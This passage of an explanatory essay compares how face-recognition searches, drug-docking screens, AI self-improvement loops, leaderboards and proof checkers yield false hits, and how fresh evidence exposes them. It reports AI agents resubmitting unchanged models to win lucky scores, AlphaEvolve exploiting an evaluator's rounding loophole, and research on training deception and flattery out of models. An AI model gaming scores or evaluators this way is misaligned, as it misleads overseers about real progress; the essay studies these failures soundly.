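The cases also don't show how often witnesses reject an innocent lookalike. If the witness rejects him, the police will usually drop the lead, and he may never learn that he was a suspect. We also can't tell from the cases how many of these mistakes the software caused, since witnesses sometimes pick innocent people whom police found in other ways.

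The fingerprint evidence has a similar gap. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications, told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 such errors. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This fits the idea that searches find misleading prints, but we would need to know what share of all identifications began with a search, because if nearly all of them did, we would expect the same of the errors.

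Detroit's settlement required police to review every arrest or warrant that followed a face search lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. This audit could fill part of the gap because it includes the cases that went well along with those that went badly. But it measures how often police lacked independent evidence, not how often they had the wrong person.

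### What the searches achieve

Police argue that face searches solve serious crimes that would otherwise have no suspect. New York's police department reported that it received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. It also said it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match, though that was before the arrest of Trevis Williams. Detectives get many leads from the software, but these figures don't show how many of the 2,510 possible matches were correct, or how many cases the police would have solved anyway.

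London's Metropolitan Police has published better figures for a different use, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. For the year to September 2025, it reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. An officer who gets an alert can stop the person and ask for identification, so the police usually discover a mistake within minutes. A detective with an image of an unknown thief can't do this, because the thief isn't there to be asked.

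A face search can also clear a suspect. Police in Florida charged Andrew Conlyn with homicide after a car crash in 2017 killed his friend, because they believed Conlyn had been driving. A passer-by had pulled him from the wreck, but nobody had taken the man's name. Years later, Conlyn's lawyer found the passer-by by running his face from police video through the search engine Clearview AI. The passer-by said Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The software only found the witness, who knew where Conlyn had been sitting because he had been at the crash.

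## Scientific and engineering searches tested on new evidence

Chemists can usually check a computer search for a new drug by making a molecule it ranked highly and testing whether it works, whereas police often never find out whether a face search was right.

### How docking programs choose molecules

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A *docking* program places a three-dimensional model of a molecule in the pocket, tries many positions and shapes, and estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. The score adds up the attractions between nearby atoms and subtracts the energy needed to pull the molecule out of the surrounding water. These calculations are rough so that the program can get through a large library of molecules. Chemists then make some of the high-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory. The share of tested molecules that work is the *hit rate*.

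Most of the molecules in these libraries have never existed, but a supplier could make them to order. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) report in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that the number of readily available molecules has grown from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion since 2016.

Searching more molecules has generally helped. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares three searches for molecules that block AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. The hit rate was 2 percent with a library of 99 million molecules, 25 percent with 1.7 billion and 37 percent with 13.2 billion. The 2 percent figure is unreliable because chemists tested only 44 molecules from that search, so it represents a single hit. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*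 (2025) reports that the hit rate only doubled between the first two searches, so the two papers probably count hits differently. It also found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests.

### Why errors gather at the top of the list

Lyu and colleagues docked larger and larger random samples of a library against three proteins. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily as the samples grew, but the best molecule's score improved faster than the rest. The researchers found that these best-scoring molecules did not fit the proteins unusually well. Their scores were too good because the program had put some in shapes they would rarely take and underestimated how strongly others bind to water. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98 percent of the top 100 had the wrong chemical form, with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

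These *artifacts* are rare, but they score so well that they rank at the top. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outscores every real candidate, and the chemists can test only 100 molecules. A library of a million molecules contains ten artifacts, which waste a tenth of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all 100 tests go to artifacts. The misplaced decimal points in the earlier example had the same effect on a large search.

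Correcting the scoring program is difficult because the artifacts are so rare that the usual trial runs, which use far fewer molecules, tend to miss them. The artifacts also differ from one protein to the next.

Lyu and colleagues suggest taking some of the test molecules from below the very top of the ranking. In their searches, artifacts had almost disappeared below the top 100,000, while the top million molecules in a billion might hardly differ in score. They simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking, the lowest running from 100,001 to 1,000,000. With large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. It works for much the same reason as quantilization, which also gives up the highest scores to avoid whatever produces them.

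This explains how larger libraries can produce both more artifacts and better hit rates. The artifacts fill a thin layer at the top of the ranking, and below it a larger library has more molecules that really bind. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, hit rates are best at around the top 1 in 100,000, and artifacts start to appear beyond the top 1 in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion, the top 1 in a million is still 13,200 molecules, far more than anyone would test.

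### Scoring the winners by a different method

Chemists can also rescore the top molecules with a second program that makes different approximations. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), Shoichet and other chemists tested this on 128 high-scoring molecules from a search against the enzyme AmpC. For 39 of them, the second score disagreed so badly with the first that they were probably artifacts. The chemists made and tested all 128. None of the 39 detectably blocked the enzyme, compared with 57 percent of the other 89. The hit rate for all 128 was 40 percent.

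The second method must be accurate as well as different from the first. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) reports that another way of modelling water identified at most 24 of the 39 artifacts and wrongly flagged nine molecules that worked. A much slower method based on simulating the binding identified 37 and flagged none that worked.

A laboratory test can also give a false positive, because some molecules clump together in solution and the clumps can block an enzyme that the single molecules don't fit. AmpC is especially prone to this, so the chemists checked their ten most potent molecules and found detectable clumps in only one.

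In *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) applied eight rescoring methods to the tested molecules from ten large searches, and none reliably separated the ones that bound from the ones that didn't. This is a harder task than catching artifacts, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. An artifact has one gross error that a different program is unlikely to repeat. But most failures are molecules that look plausible in every program and still don't bind, like the 43 percent of unflagged molecules that failed in the AmpC test. Rescoring can therefore remove many of the worst candidates without identifying which of the rest will work.

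Human inspection has a similar limit. In a search of 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor, 24 percent of the tested molecules worked. According to the review *G protein-coupled receptors*, choosing molecules by eye led to more potent ones but did not raise the hit rate. A chemist who inspects a docked molecule sees it where the program placed it, so if that position is wrong, she may be judging an arrangement that never occurs.

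### AI agents that search for training methods

AI research increasingly involves searches of this kind, in which an AI agent proposes changes and a benchmark scores them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results for up to two days. In most cases they tried 150 to 220 methods.

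The search score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on every one. For deception, the best method closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, but for flattery it closed only 26 percent.

The researchers then tested the winners on evidence the agents had not used. On an unseen benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a third test, an AI auditor invented new situations and tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

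This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements and not just lucky scores. But the researchers used the hidden benchmark both to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and to measure those models. The audit is a more independent test because they had not used it to choose anything. However, the auditor and its judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, a relative of the model that designed the methods, and both models might fail to recognise some of the same bad behaviour.

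Using several benchmarks also seems to have mattered. When the agents searched on a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

The check for side effects was much weaker, so even ten passes were poor evidence that the methods did no harm. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten models' scores for following instructions fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check used only 200 prompts for this skill, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on the skill and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

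Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its task, and none became the reported method.

### Loops that overstate their own progress

Luck can inflate the best result of a search even when no cheating is involved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a fixed set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the search.

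In the main experiment, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the fixed set than on the 600 held-out questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Some of the progress was still real. In sorting questions by type, loops that started from a one-sentence instruction gained about 14 to 24 points on the held-out questions.

When the starting instruction was already good, loops that used 16 questions reported large gains but made no real progress on average. With 256 questions, they reported smaller gains, most of which were real. The table gives average gains in percentage points from the first four runs of each kind.

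| Questions used in the search | Task | Gain the loop reported | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Sorting questions by type | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| 16 | Sorting bank customers' queries | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | Sorting questions by type | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 256 | Sorting bank customers' queries | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Hu and Tang also tried building confirmation into the loop. The model chose a new version on half of the fixed set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. This did no better than keeping whatever scored best. One likely reason is that the loop reused the same second half every round. After several rounds, the surviving instruction has been selected on both halves, so the second half is no longer new evidence.

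Testing the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions measured progress better. It used about a tenth of the resources that the search did, and it removed the exaggeration on average. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so 64 questions can show that a claimed 15-point gain isn't real, but they can't confirm a 3-point gain.

### Publishing the best of many private versions

Companies can produce the same bias by choosing which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

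Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and chance gave each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-rated version would then appear about 20 points better than it was. Singh, Nan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received different ratings.

New votes after the release will gradually correct the part of the winner's rating that came from luck, but not the part that came from a preference the voters share. If voters like long, cheerful answers more than accurate ones, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick one that gives long, cheerful answers, and later voters will like it too.

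### Mathematical searches and loose evaluators

Even when a mathematical search scores its results by precise calculation, it can exploit a mistake in the program that does the calculation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite computer programs and an evaluator to score what the programs produce. It matched the best known answer on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

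AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes. In one problem, the gowas to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Because computers usually round decimals, the evaluator accepted distances that agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the differences between distances too small for the evaluator to detect. A random polygon would practically never have passed, so testing the evaluator on random polygons would have made it look very reliable.

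The mathematicians had to work hard to build evaluators without such loopholes. They could use exact arithmetic, or calculate the largest possible rounding error and give credit only for what remained after allowing for it. Both methods may reject some good answers.

### Why a proof checker survives a huge search

Formal proof takes this approach furthest. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, each step must follow from basic axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the *kernel* checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

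Suppose an AI makes a billion attempts to prove something, all of them wrong. A human referee who accepts one wrong proof in 10,000 would accept 100,000 of them, while a sound kernel would accept none. The precision ceiling described earlier therefore doesn't apply to the kernel, even though the AI is searching directly for whatever the kernel will accept.

A proof can also be too long for anyone to read. If an AI wrote a proof with 20 million lines, a person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than seven months to finish it, but the kernel can check every step.

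People could rely on such an argument without following it, but they would have to make sure it proved the right thing.

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone trying to state it writes "differ by at most 2" and forgets to say that the two primes must be different. An AI can then prove the statement by pairing each prime with itself. Lean will correctly accept the proof, but the proof shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid already proved. A strong search will probably find this loophole in the statement.

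A definition can also be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is one half. A mathematician can read that statement in a minute, but she also has to check how the zeta function is defined, since a correct proof that used the wrong definition would be about something else. One way to test the definition is to prove known facts from it, such as that the function's value at 2 is π²/6. For any theorem, someone should also check that the proof adds no new axioms and has no steps marked as unfinished.

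The kernel could also have a bug. It is much shorter than the proofs it checks, so experts can examine it closely, but an AI that tries millions of proofs might find a bug they missed. Running the finished proof through a second checker, written by other people, is a strong safeguard because the search never used that checker, and a proof that exploits a bug in the first is unlikely to exploit one in the second.

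### What exposed false hits and what confirmed true ones

The evidence that was easiest to gather exposed false hits better than it confirmed true ones. A second docking score caught artifacts, and 64 fresh questions were enough to show that a loop's claims were overstated, but many molecules that passed the second score still failed in the laboratory. Chemists confirmed a molecule by measuring whether it blocked the enzyme, which was the effect they wanted. A formal proof similarly confirms a theorem once people have checked the statement. Chen and colleagues' audit comes closer than a benchmark to measuring what they wanted, but it still doesn't measure how a model behaves in ordinary use.

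Evidence also stops being new once a search uses it. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time using the audit score to guide the search. The best result closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, close to the released model's 72 percent. But it was the highest of more than 50 attempts, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated, and confirming it would take a test that the search had not used.
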